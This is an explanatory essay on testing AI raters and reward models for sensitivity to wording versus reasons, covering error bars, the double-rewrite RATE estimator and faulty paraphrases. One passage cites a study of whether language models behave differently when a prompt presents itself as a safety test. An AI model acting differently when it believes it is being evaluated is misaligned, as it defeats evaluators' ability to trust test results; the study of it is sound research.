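"Definitely replace the boiler," "There is no doubt that you should replace the boiler" and "Replace the boiler" are all more confident than the original advice. A rater might like the first but find the second pompous and the third rude. None of these reactions is *the* effect of confidence. As Yang and colleagues put it, a feature's effect is ill-defined until someone specifies how to put the feature into words. They borrow the term *treatment variation irrelevance* from causal inference for the assumption that every version of a change has the same effect. Edits to text often violate this assumption.

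They list three remedies. The tester can define the change so narrowly that only one version remains, show that the effect is stable across many versions, or settle for an average over versions. Their own method averages over versions, so its results apply to the wordings they used and not to gender itself.

The first remedy nearly works for the price of a repair, since there are few ways to write £90. To test confidence, the tester should write several framing edits and report the spread as well as the average. An average near zero could mean that the rater ignores confidence, or that "Definitely" raises the score as much as "There is no doubt" lowers it. Using several generators also helps. Wang and colleagues had language models from three companies write their variants, because an effect that appears with all three is less likely to come from the way one model writes.

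### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, a model judge compares each of 200 responses with its own rival answer. The judge's choice changes for 16 responses (8%) when it sees identical text again, for 28 (14%) after a paraphrase, and for 82 (41%) after a reason-altering edit. Of those 82 changes, 76 are in the predicted direction and 6 in the opposite direction.

To find the uncertainty in framing sensitivity, the tester scores each response. Suppose 6 responses change on both the repeat and the paraphrase. Then 22 change only on the paraphrase and score +1, 10 change only on the repeat and score −1, and the other 168 score 0. The average is 0.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.40. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. The table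 is also based on the assumption that 18 responses change on both the paraphrase and the reason-altering edit.

| Measure | Calculation | Result in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing sensitivity | 14% − 8% | 6 | 0.5 to 11.5 |
| Reason-altering edits compared with paraphrases | 41% − 14% | 27 | 19 to 35 |
| Reason sensitivity | 38% − 3% | 35 | 28 to 42 |

The judge clearly responds to reasons more than to rewording. It probably responds to wording too, but 200 responses are too few to show whether that effect is negligible or fairly serious. The 41% does not mean that the judge ignored the reasons in the other 59% of cases, since a cheaper repair may weaken the advice without making the rival answer better.

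Testers don't need to subtract the changes seen in repeat ratings from reason sensitivity, because random changes in the two directions normally cancel. They don't cancel if the tester selects responses because they won their first comparison, since some won by luck and the only possible change is from a win to a loss. The tester should use one rating to select the responses and a fresh one to measure them.

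The 6-point difference understates the share of choices that wording reversed, because a random change can undo a change caused by the wording and leave the choice looking stable. If every response were equally prone to random changes, the share of settled choices that paraphrasing reversed would be (14 − 8) / (100 − 2 × 8), with the rates in percent, or about 7%. For reason-altering edits, the same correction raises the estimate from 33 points to 39%.

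However, some responses are more prone to random changes than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the judges that Ayyagari tested, changed about 5% of its verdicts overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) show in *JudgeSense* that if a judge picks a response with probability p under one wording and q under another, the subtraction gives (p − q)² on average, provided that the repeats cover both wordings equally. The 6 points could therefore mean that paraphrasing completely reverses 12 of the 200 choices, or that it moves 48 of them between certainty and a 50% chance.

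The subtraction can also make an inconsistent judge look robust. Bellibatlu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and reworded the judge's instructions instead of the response. When they sent the model each summary directly, its ratings agreed 99.8% of the time on identical prompts and 79.2% on reworded ones, a gap of about 21 points. When they used agent software that sent the summaries in batches of fifty, agreement fell to 68.4% and 56.0%. The gap shrank to about 12 points even though the judge had become less consistent on both kinds of prompt. They therefore don't interpret any result where agreement on identical prompts is below 90%, a threshold the hypothetical judge narrowly meets at 92%.

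### Several variants of one response

Testers often write several paraphrases of each response. With three per response, the example would have 600 results, and treating them as independent would give the 14% rate a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But results for the same response may not be independent, because if it is nearly tied with its rival, approval may change under all three paraphrases. If the three results always agreed, the standard error would still be 2.5 points, the same as with 200 results. The true standard error is usually between these two values.

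Treating related questions as independent can greatly understate the standard error. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that for a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated this way.

The simplest solution is to average the results for each response and calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. For more complicated measures, the tester can use a *bootstrap*. A program draws 200 responses at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps every rating for each one. It recalculates framing sensitivity and reason sensitivity, then repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure gives its 95% confidence interval. Each response's ratings have to stay together because drawing the paraphrases and the reason-altering edits separately would ignore that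 they came from the same responses.

Extra ratings of the same response bring diminishing returns. In an example from Miller, answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and answering four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Adding new questions can keep reducing it past that limit. Adding source responses is therefore usually the better way to narrow the interval, while writing more paraphrases of each is mainly useful for learning how much the result depends on the wording.

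Source responses can be related too. If the 200 responses answer only 40 prompts, the program should draw whole prompts, each with all its responses. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that one of their sets of 250 items came from just 50 search topics. They recalculated their intervals by drawing whole topics, and in that case their conclusions held.

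## Unrequested changes and the method of rewriting twice

If the generator makes the same unrequested change to every response, adding more responses narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a tester asks for more confident versions of 1,000 answers that people typed in a hurry, and the generator also corrects the spelling. If the rater gives misspelled answers lower scores, the confident versions will score higher even if confidence makes no difference.

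Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to adjust one feature and change nothing else, but the sample rewrites they publish contain many unrequested changes. One casual answer about video games began "it evolved from the very first first person shooters", without a capital letter. When they asked for a longer version, GPT-4o also tidied the writing. Another response asked the user what "task rabbit" meant. When told to make it more positive, GPT-4o explained what Task Rabbit is. GPT-4o so often answered questions it was supposed to rewrite that Reber and colleagues added an instruction against doing so.

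Rewriting twice also changed the scores. If rewriting altered only the sentiment, making a negative response positive and then negative again should return the scores to roughly where they began. Reber and colleagues tried this on responses from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with AI assistants, and the scores from a reward model called ArmoRM had a visibly different distribution afterwards.

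Unrequested changes can also get into training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on answers that a language model has rewritten to make one attribute worse. It describes these rewrites as approximations, because nobody can change exactly one attribute of a text. If the worse answer in each pair were always a rewrite and the better one always an original, the reward model could learn to recognise the language model's style instead of the fault.

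An unrequested change is a problem if the tester wants to show that a rater rewards confidence, because a change in spelling, for example, could also explain the result. An extra surface change does little harm if the tester only wants to know whether the rater reacts to surface features at all. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses pairs of originals and rewrites for this second purpose. It changes the formatting, length or order of what a panel of model judges sees, then combines the judges' scores so that whatever responded to those changes counts for less. This works as long as the quality of the response stays the same.

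Some edits don't need a language model. Shin and Sala use fixed rules to add markup or swap two candidate answers word for word, so nothing else changes. Changing the tone requires new wording, and Reber and colleagues developed the method of rewriting twice for such edits.

### One rewrite or two

They call the method RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It estimates the *average treatment effect* of a feature, a term from causal inference. Imagine two versions of every response, identical except that one has the feature and the other lacks it. With R standing for the reward model's score:

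> Average treatment effect = average of R(version with the feature) − R(version without it)

Each film review is either positive or negative, so the tester has only one version of each response. The *naive estimator* compares the average scores of the positive and negative reviews, but these reviews also differ in other ways.

The *single-rewrite estimator* uses the generator to write the missing version. The *rewrite error* is the difference between the score of the generator's version and the score a perfect version would have received. The tester can't measure this error because the perfect version doesn't exist. RATE avoids the need to measure it by comparing two texts whose scores should both include the error.

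| Estimator | If the original has the feature | If the original lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(original) − R(rewrite without it) | R(rewrite with it) − R(original) |
| RATE | R(second rewrite, with it again) − R(first rewrite, without it) | R(first rewrite, with it) − R(second rewrite, without it again) |

Averaging each column separately gives one effect for responses that started with the feature and another for those that started without it. These can differ, since scores may fall more when a helpful answer is made unhelpful than they rise when an unhelpful answer is made helpful. RATE weights the two averages by the share of responses in each group to get the overall effect.

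To test the method, Reber and colleagues varied whether a film review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't affect its score. One review in their data begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". FsfairX, a published reward model, scored it −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o for a version that began with a consonant, it wrote "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and corrected the other typos, which raised the score to −5.6. When they asked for a vowel again, GPT-4o put "It was" back at the start but kept the correct spelling, and the score stayed at −5.6.

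With one rewrite, the estimated effect of the vowel is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, a large penalty for an irrelevant feature. With two rewrites, the estimated effect is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

### Why the errors cancel

The proof divides a response into three parts: the target feature, whatever rewriting never changes (such as the topic), and whatever rewriting may change by accident (such as spelling). It then makes two assumptions.

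The first is that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o must be as likely to fix a typo when it makes a review positive as when it makes one negative. The changes can vary from one rewrite to the next, as long as they follow the same distribution in both directions.

The second is that the accidental changes have an additive effect on the score. Correct spelling, for example, must add the same number of points to a positive review as to a negative one, whatever the review is about. The score is then A + B, where A depends on the target feature and the untouched parts, and B depends on the parts that rewriting may change.

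Take a response that has the feature. Let A₁ be the value of A with the feature and A₀ the value without it. Let B₁ be the value of B after the first rewrite and B₂ the value after the second. Then:

> R(second rewrite) − R(first rewrite) = (A₁ + B₂) − (A₀ + B₁) = (A₁ − A₀) + (B₂ − B₁)

The two versions in a perfect pair would have the same B, so the true effect is A₁ − A₀. For any one response, B₂ − B₁ may not be zero, but it averages to zero across responses because, by the first assumption, B₁ and B₂ have the same average. The argument for responses that lack the feature is the same with the signs reversed. The second rewrite adds some random variation, which shrinks as the number of responses grows.

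With only one rewrite, the same algebra leaves a term equal to the B of the original minus the B of the rewrite. When tidying raises scores, the estimate is therefore too low for responses that have the feature. It is too high for responses that lack the feature, because the rewrite is then the version that has it. In a balanced dataset where both groups need equal tidying, these errors cancel and the average is right. But someone testing rater approval often makes every edit in the same direction, for example by asking for a more confident version of each response, and then the errors don't cancel.

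Reber and colleagues present the theorem as proof that imperfect rewrites can give a correct estimate under some conditions, which wasn't obvious beforehand. They don't claim that the theorem's assumptions always hold.

### The experiments

The vowel experiment added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel and raised the share of misspelled words step by step. The naive and single-rewrite estimators showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

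Rewriting twice can work even when the generator doesn't correct every typo. In its first rewrite of a badly misspelled review, GPT-4o fixed the opening sentence but left errors such as "movei" and "teh" in the rest, and the second rewrite left them too. ArmoRM scored the original 0.0520 and the two rewrites 0.0618 and 0.0620. The remaining typos lowered both rewrites' scores, so they had almost no effect on the comparison between them.

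In another test with a known answer, Reber and colleagues treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model. Its score should depend on whether a review is positive, not on its length. They drew samples of about 9,000 film reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate of length's effect was large. The single-rewrite estimate was near zero but became more negative as the correlation grew, while RATE's stayed near zero.

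A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores while varying how strongly helpfulness and complexity were correlated in the data. The true effect is unknown, but it shouldn't depend on which responses the tester samples. The naive estimate rose as the correlation increased. Both estimates based on rewrites stayed nearly constant, and RATE's varied less.

Reber and colleagues compared the naive estimator with RATE on leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They conclude that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. This is plausible, because people who write long answers probably also take more care over them, and a naive comparison mistakes the effect of that care for an effect of length.

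Two of the published samples show how a second rewrite can change the result even when the tester avoids the naive comparison. Both are answers people wrote on a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and ArmoRM scored them.

| Answer | Original | Longer rewrite | Shortened again | Effect of length, one rewrite | Effect of length, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game controls | 0.117 | 0.155 | 0.147 | +0.038 | +0.007 |
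| Why shaking helps after a stretch | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |

For the answer about games, most of the apparent reward for length remained after GPT-4o shortened the text again, so something else must have caused it, probably the tidier writing. For the answer about stretching, the effect changed sign. These are single examples, but they show why the choice of baseline matters.

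The finding also affects attempts to correct length bias. The company NCSOFT designed a reward model to fix several supposed biases in FsfairX, including a preference for long answers. By RATE's estimate, the improvement was smaller than in the naive comparison, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

Length can still affect scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a Llama model write correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, then expand the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model based on DeBERTa scored the correct solution above an incorrect one 49.5% of the time when the correct one was short and 83.7% when it was long. For a newer reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. Because the same model wrote both lengths, a difference in house style is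 less likely to explain these changes. However, the instruction to expand the solutions also asked for more explanation and context, so the longer ones differed in more than word count.

### Where the method fails

RATE fails when the unrequested changes depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, a model usually lengthens a response when told to make it more helpful and shortens it when told to make it less helpful. B₁ and B₂ then have different averages, so the estimate includes the effect of length no matter how many responses the tester uses.

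The tester has to decide in advance whether extra length belongs in the estimate, since extra detail can reasonably be considered part of being helpful. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) makes this decision an explicit step. The user specifies what must stay fixed, and the method searches for influential features only in the rest. In the paper's example, an instructor who wants a course description that attracts more students may make it more direct but can't change the subject from Bayesian statistics to organic chemistry. In a test of framing, the reasons should stay fixed.

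Some evidence suggests that the quality of rewrites depends on whether they add or remove a feature. The model judges that He and colleagues used gave direct rewrites about 9.4 out of 10 for adding a feature, at least a point more than for removing one. Each score covers both the target feature and the rest of the text, so it doesn't show which of the two was worse when a feature was removed.

A steady estimate doesn't rule out this problem. In the experiment with helpfulness and complexity, an error that always accompanied the request for more help would have shifted RATE's estimate by the same amount at every step, leaving the line flat. The vowel experiment could have exposed such an error because the right answer was zero, but it only tested the instruction about vowels. A tester should therefore compare the two sets of rewrites directly for unrequested differences, such as in length,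 spelling and layout.

Rewriting twice also can't recover information that the first rewrite removed. One user in the samples asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the response listed five titles with their artists and chart positions. When asked to make the response less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s." and listed none. When asked to make that sentence helpful, it had no songs to work with, so it wrote a friendlier introduction and still listed none.

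| Helpful original | Original score | Less helpful rewrite | "Helpful" again | Effect of helpfulness, one rewrite | Effect of helpfulness, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of five songs | 0.102 | 0.059 | 0.068 | +0.043 | +0.009 |
| Summary of anxiety treatments | 0.164 | 0.047 | 0.040 | +0.117 | −0.007 |

The result was even worse for the summary of anxiety treatments. GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking." The second rewrite treated this as a request from a user and asked for more details. The double comparison implies that helpfulness slightly lowers the score, which is plainly wrong for this response, so the single rewrite gives a better estimate here.

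The boiler advice would have the same problem if the first rewrite dropped the £900. Showing the original to the generator again would supply the figure, but the generator might also copy the original's wording and spelling, and the two rewrites would no longer match. Having both instructions list the facts to keep is probably safer.

The additivity assumption can also fail, because raters may react differently to the same wording depending on the content of the response. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers to factual questions. On one set of questions, the Allen Institute's reward model preferred the plain version 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the correct answer first, but only 23.5% of the time when it hadn't. The other reward models varied less. A generator that accidentally softened responses could therefore raise one answer's score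 and lower another's.

If additivity fails but direction makes no difference, RATE still gives a useful measure of the feature's effect in text that the generator has tidied, because the two rewrites have the same distribution of accidental changes. Suppose a harsh tone lowers the rating by 1 point in neat writing and by 3 points in writing full of typos. If the generator corrects every typo, RATE will estimate the effect as 1 point even for a set of responses full of typos, where it is really 3.

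### Comparing two paraphrases

RATE measures one named feature with two opposite states, whereas framing sensitivity concerns any rewording that keeps the reasons. The nearest equivalent of rewriting twice is to have the generator paraphrase the same response twice and compare the two paraphrases, which corrects some faults but hides others.

| What the generator does | Original compared with one paraphrase | Two paraphrases compared |
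|---|---|---|
| Corrects the spelling in both paraphrases | The result includes the rater's reaction to spelling | The reaction to spelling drops out |
| Writes both paraphrases in its own style | The result includes any preference for that style | The preference drops out, so the test can't detect it |
| Drops the same caveat from both | The loss looks like a reaction to wording | The loss is invisible, and the result applies to a response without the caveat |
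| Drops a caveat from only one | The loss looks like a reaction to wording if the tester uses the faulty paraphrase | The loss looks like a reaction to wording |

Suppose a rater gives the original boiler advice 5 points and both paraphrases 7. The score differs by 2 between the original and either paraphrase, and by 0 between the two paraphrases. Both results are correct, because the rater prefers either polished wording to the original but has no preference between the two. A tester who reported only the 0 would miss the preference for the paraphrases over the original, which matters if the generator's style is common in the training data. It is therefore best to report both comparisons.

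Content changes that both rewrites share are harder to notice because they don't show up in the scores. One of the vowel rewrites turned "My girlfriend" into "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite produced "My ex-girlfriend". The reward model's scores barely changed, but both rewrites described a different relationship from the original.

For reason-altering edits, the tester can start from a paraphrase. The generator tidies the boiler advice once, with the £900 intact, and a find-and-replace then produces the £90 version. Both versions include the same tidying and differ only in the price. This works for a figure or a name, but removing an inference usually requires new sentences, and the generator may make further changes while writing them.

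### Reward models and the style of particular language models

A preference for the generator's style is a realistic concern. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of particular language models. They took 4,800 responses by 24 language models to prompts from real users, and had ten language models calculate how likely each response was. Dividing the log-likelihood by the length of the text in bytes made the figures comparable. Likelihood alone mostly shows how ordinary a text is, so they subtracted the typical figure for the other models:

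> Relative likelihood for a model = its log-likelihood per byte − the median for the other nine models

A high value means the text is more typical of that model than of the others. Fein and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this value and the scores of five reward models. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

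The average size of the correlation was only 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model, but some pairings were much stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Text typical of Gemma-2-9b-it had a correlation of −0.23 with the scores of the DeBERTa reward model. The squared correlation, a rough measure of how much of the variation in score ranks is associated with style, is about 1% on average and 14% for the strongest pairing.

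The reward models did not simply favour text typical of related language models. The reward model with the 0.37 correlation is a version of Qwen3-0.6B, but its correlation with text typical of Qwen3-0.6B was −0.05.

This evidence shows only a correlation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may assign relatively high likelihood to text that is better for other reasons, and Fein and colleagues acknowledge that style is entangled with content. A direct test would have several generators paraphrase the same responses and compare the scores. If style does affect scores, the generator's style could raise or lower the score of every paraphrase in a test. Rewriting twice would remove this effect from the estimate if the generator's style were equally strong in both directions.

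### Adjusting for differences statistically

A tester can also try to measure unrequested changes and adjust for them instead of cancelling them. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, propose a method for this called *covariate residualization*. They strengthen a chosen feature inside a language model while it writes, then compare texts in which the feature is strong with texts in which it is weak. The two groups also differ in other ways, because strengthening one feature disturbs others.

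An *embedding* is a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning and style. The natural approach of comparing texts with similar embeddings fails because the embedding also records the feature under test. To find the effect of confidence, the tester would need a confident text and an unconfident one with the same embedding, and there are none. Statisticians call this a violation of *positivity*, the requirement that both versions be possible for any values of the controls.

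Feldman and colleagues therefore remove information about the feature from the embedding before using its numbers as controls. They predict each number from whether the feature is strong or weak, and keep only the difference between the actual value and the prediction. A simpler version drops the direction in which the embeddings vary most, since that direction often contains much of the information about the feature.

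They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where δ is how much the other relevant features still differ between the two groups after the adjustment, and L is how strongly the outcome responds to such differences. They tested the method on 607,500 generated texts with simulated outcomes and a true average effect of 5. The method had much less bias and error than an adjustment that used the full embeddings.

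The method works less well when the generator makes the same unrequested change consistently. When the feature has only two levels, strong and weak, predicting a number from it means taking the average for each group. Subtracting the prediction therefore removes every average difference between the groups, including those caused by unrequested changes. Suppose confidence adds 1 point, and the generator also corrects the spelling in every confident version, which adds another 2. The adjusted embeddings no longer reflect the better spelling of the confident versions, so δ stays large and the estimated effect of confidence remains 3 points instead of 1.

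The simulations were unlikely to expose this weakness, because Feldman and colleagues built the outcomes from the adjusted embeddings, which no longer contained those average differences. They did not test the method on scores from reward models or people. Rewriting twice is the more direct remedy for spelling corrections that occur in both directions. Statistical adjustment may still help with differences that vary from one text to the next, such as an occasional change of topic.

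## Paraphrases that change content and reason edits that fail

A generator used to change only the wording of a response, for example by correcting a typo, can also change a reason by accident. If the tester treats the result as a paraphrase, this *silent content change* can make a rater look too sensitive to wording. The opposite fault occurs when an edit meant to alter the reasons leaves every important one intact, which makes a careful rater look indifferent to reasons.

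### Kinds of silent content change

The examples below come from hypothetical advice about boilers. Each paraphrase reads naturally, and a tester skimming hundreds of variants could easily accept it.

| Kind | Original | Faulty paraphrase | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "The boiler is likely to fail." | "The boiler is going to fail." | A likelihood became a certainty |
| Scope | "This model often fails after ten years." | "Boilers often fail after ten years." | A claim about one model now covers them all |
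| Quantity | "The repair costs £900." | "The repair costs several hundred pounds." | An exact price became a vague one |
| Cause | "Boilers that miss their yearly service fail more often." | "Missing the yearly service makes boilers fail." | An association became a cause |
| Omitted caveat | "Replace it, unless it is under warranty." | "Replace it." | An exception disappeared |
| Implied advice | "Some owners top up the pressure themselves." | "You can top up the pressure yourself." | A remark about other people became a suggestion |
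| Intended audience | "Ask a gas engineer to check the burner." | "Check the burner." | The advice now suits an engineer, not a householder |

Certainty is especially easy to change by accident because it is partly a matter of tone. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a paper on bias in peer reviews by language models, includes a prompt for making academic writing sound more confident. It tells the generator to "prefer more certain epistemic expressions over less certain ones" where the original meaning permits, but not to alter the "substantive strength or scope" of any claim. Deleting "we believe that" from a sentence whose evidence is already plain satisfies both instructions. Changing "suggests" to "shows" violates the second because it strengthens the claim.

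Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, list common paraphrase failures, though in prompts rather than responses. They were testing whether language models behave differently when a prompt describes itself as a safety test, so they needed pairs of prompts that request the same thing. A pair is faulty if one prompt asks for a single example and the other for a list, or one for prose and the other for code. It is also faulty if the prompts address readers with different levels of knowledge, or name different things, such as Windows and an unspecified operating system. Another fault is for one prompt to ask how to do something and the other to ask why it is dangerous.

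Most of these failures can also occur when a response is paraphrased. The paraphrase can change the response's audience or scope, and replacing an explanation of a risk with instructions changes the implied advice. The list does not cover changes in certainty or cause, or omitted caveats, probably because prompts mostly contain requests while responses contain claims.

Burnat and Davidson count two prompts as equivalent if a cooperative model would give essentially the same acceptable answers to both and a cautious model would refuse both. A similar rule for responses would count two versions as equivalent if a reader who trusted either one would believe the same things and act the same way. By that rule, "several hundred pounds" might be a fair paraphrase of £900 for someone curious about boilers, but not for someone comparing quotes.

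Equivalence is often a matter of degree. Burnat and Davidson score prompt pairs for equivalence from 1 to 5. They give a 4 to a pair with one prompt about the blood alcohol level at which people are unsafe to drive and another about which levels correlate with impaired driving. Their pilot used a language model in place of the three human annotators they planned to use, and it gave 13 of 20 pairs a 4 and the other seven a 5.

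Whether a paraphrase is faithful also depends on the user's question. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a multiple-choice question asks which two terms people use to describe weather. One option is "wind direction and amount of erosion", and its paraphrase is "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The paraphrase keeps the facts, but both annotators pointed out that the question asks for two *terms*, which the paraphrase no longer gives.

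### How often paraphrasing changes meaning

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 of how often paraphrases change meaning vary widely, partly because they count different things. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), Claude paraphrased 250 profiles made up of tweets, and two models judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning. GPT-4.1 rejected 2.4% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 8.0%, so the choice of judge alone more than tripled the rejection rate.

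The rejection rate also varies with the source texts. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rejected between 13% and 16% of the paraphrases in one dataset and between 41% and 61% in another. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, would have accepted many of the paraphrases rejected in the second dataset, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini was too strict there. GPT-5-mini disagreed with only about 1% to 2% of GPT-4o-mini's acceptances.

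Agreement between two model judges doesn't prove that a paraphrase preserves meaning, because both may miss the same change. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) presents software for editing prompts in ways meant to preserve their meaning. In one published example, the judge, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled "What is the capital of France" as having the same meaning as an edited question that begins "Why did the capital of France". The display cuts off the rest of the edited question, but a "why" question is very unlikely to have the same answer.

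In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had human annotators check 4,452 paraphrases that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 had written of short scenarios from BBQ, a test of social bias in language models. The models were given a specific instruction for each paraphrase, such as replacing only the prepositions or switching between the active and passive voice. A valid paraphrase had to follow the instruction, preserve the meaning and sound natural. When the instruction was to switch voice, only about 33% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 39% of DeepSeek's were valid. More than half of the errors in these paraphrases were failures to follow the instruction, so the rate of meaning change was much lower than the failure rate.

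One example in Chataigner and colleagues' instructions has the fault they wanted to avoid. It shows how to make an informal sentence formal, and turns "my lil guy" into "my companion". The original could easily be about the writer's small son, but the formal version suggests a friend or partner. A generator that imitates the example may make similar changes in meaning.

The most detailed figures come from *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which had language models revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, listed the claims in each original and recorded whether the revision kept, strengthened, weakened, retracted or dropped each one, or narrowed it to the tested settings. When asked only to polish the paragraph, six models weakened or narrowed between 3% and 11% of the claims and retracted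 almost none.

Those rates are per claim, but a tester needs the rate per variant. The 77 paragraphs contain 482 claims, or about six each. GPT-6-astra softened 9% of the claims under the plainest polishing instruction. If those claims were spread at random, about 45% of the paragraphs would contain at least one. Softened claims probably cluster in certain paragraphs, which would lower that figure, but a long response still gives a model more chances to make an error than a short one. The 3% to 11% range also excludes any claims that the models made stronger.

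These figures depend on DeepSeek's judgement. Two other models agreed only moderately with it about which claims had become softer. When the instruction was to address a reviewer's likely concerns, DeepSeek marked 46 of GPT-6-astra's changes as retractions, but the two PhD students who checked them agreed on only 18.

The comparison between instructions is more reliable, since DeepSeek tracked the claims in the same way each time. GPT-6-astra softened 7% to 11% of claims when polishing. When Liao and colleagues asked it to revise the paragraph "so that it is scientifically accurate", it softened 31% and retracted 6.6%. A tester who adds "make sure everything is accurate" to a paraphrase instruction may therefore get more content changes, because the generator also corrects the response. Telling it to keep every claim equally strong, even if the claim seems wrong, is probably safer.

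Language models do not necessarily soften claims. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. This is only a correlation, since authors' habits may have changed for other reasons, but widespread softening would have the opposite effect.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, under five kinds of instruction. They compared embeddings of the essays before and after editing. The models' edits moved most essays in the same direction, whereas the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied. Even edits that were supposed to fix only grammar produced a noticeable shift.

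Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, so these shifts don't measure how often meaning changed. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged them to do more than fix the grammar. But some edits clearly changed the meaning. One student wrote that the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to edit the grammar, reversed the first claim, writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready but dropped the "perhaps".

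### Reason-altering edits that fail

The edit to the student's essay reversed the main reason but kept the conclusion, so the argument no longer makes sense. Edits that are *meant* to change a reason can fail in this way and in others.

| Fault | Example | How the rater may react |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant changes | The boiler's age goes from ten years to eleven | Approval stays the same, and the rater looks insensitive to reasons |
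| The response contradicts the edit | The repair costs £90 in the first sentence and £900 in the last | The rater uses the old figure, or objects to the contradiction |
| The argument stops making sense | "The boiler is nearly new, so it will soon wear out." | Approval falls because the sentence is absurd |
| The new detail is unbelievable | The repair costs 90p | The rater stops trusting the whole response |

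The first fault affected between a tenth and a quarter of the edits that Bhowal and colleagues' medical editor made for yes-or-no and similar questions.

Approval can fall even when an edit removes something a careful reader would find unnecessary. Liao and colleagues had Grok 4.7 edit 144 paragraphs that other models had revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. It deleted caveats and limits that had no basis in the original paragraphs. On a scale from 1 to 10, two model judges rated the overall quality of the trimmed paragraphs 0.82 points lower on average. But when two PhD students checked 60 such qualifications against the full papers, they agreed that 36 were redundant and 16 were warranted.

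Counting these deletions as reason-altering edits would credit the judges with noticing content that mostly didn't matter. Two other explanations are possible. The students had read the full papers, while the judges saw a single paragraph, where a caveat may be more useful. The deletions also shortened the text, which may itself have lowered the scores. The score fell by 0.41 points in the third of cases where Grok removed the smallest share of words, and by 1.24 points in the third where it removed the largest.

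An edit that makes the response incoherent is harder to deal with than one that does nothing, because incoherence usually lowers approval, which is also what the tester usually predicts for a reason-altering edit. A rater who dislikes contradictions but never considers the cost of the repair would then seem to be weighing the reasons. To check for this, the tester could add a contradiction about something irrelevant, such as the colour of the boiler. If approval falls as much as it does after the price edit, the price edit is very weak evidence that the rater considers the cost.

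An argument can be weak and still be coherent. The £90 version of the boiler advice makes a weaker case, but the boiler's age and likelihood of failure still support the advice.

### How the two faults bias the results

Let *f* be the share of faithful paraphrases that change approval, and *s* the share of successful reason-altering edits that change it. Let *c* be the share of paraphrases that accidentally change content, and *v* the share of reason-altering edits that fail. Suppose that a faulty paraphrase changes approval as often as a successful reason-altering edit does, and that a failed reason-altering edit changes it only as often as a faithful paraphrase does. The rates that the tester observes are then:

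> Observed rate for paraphrases: F = (1 − c)f + cs
>
> Observed rate for reason-altering edits: S = vf + (1 − v)s

Take a rater with f = 0.05 and s = 0.50, and suppose that 10% of the paraphrases and 20% of the reason-altering edits are faulty. Then:

> F = 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.095
>
> S = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.41

The observed rate at which the rater reacts to wording is almost double the true rate, while the observed rate for reasons is lower than the true rate by less than a fifth. As a result, the two observed rates differ by a factor of about four, although the true rates differ by a factor of ten. Even a rater who never reacted to wording would seem to do so 5% of the time.

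Subtracting one equation from the other gives S − F = (1 − c − v)(s − f). The faults therefore shrink the gap between the two rates, here by 30%. The gap also shrinks for a poor rater, who reacts more to wording than to reasons, and this makes the rater look better.

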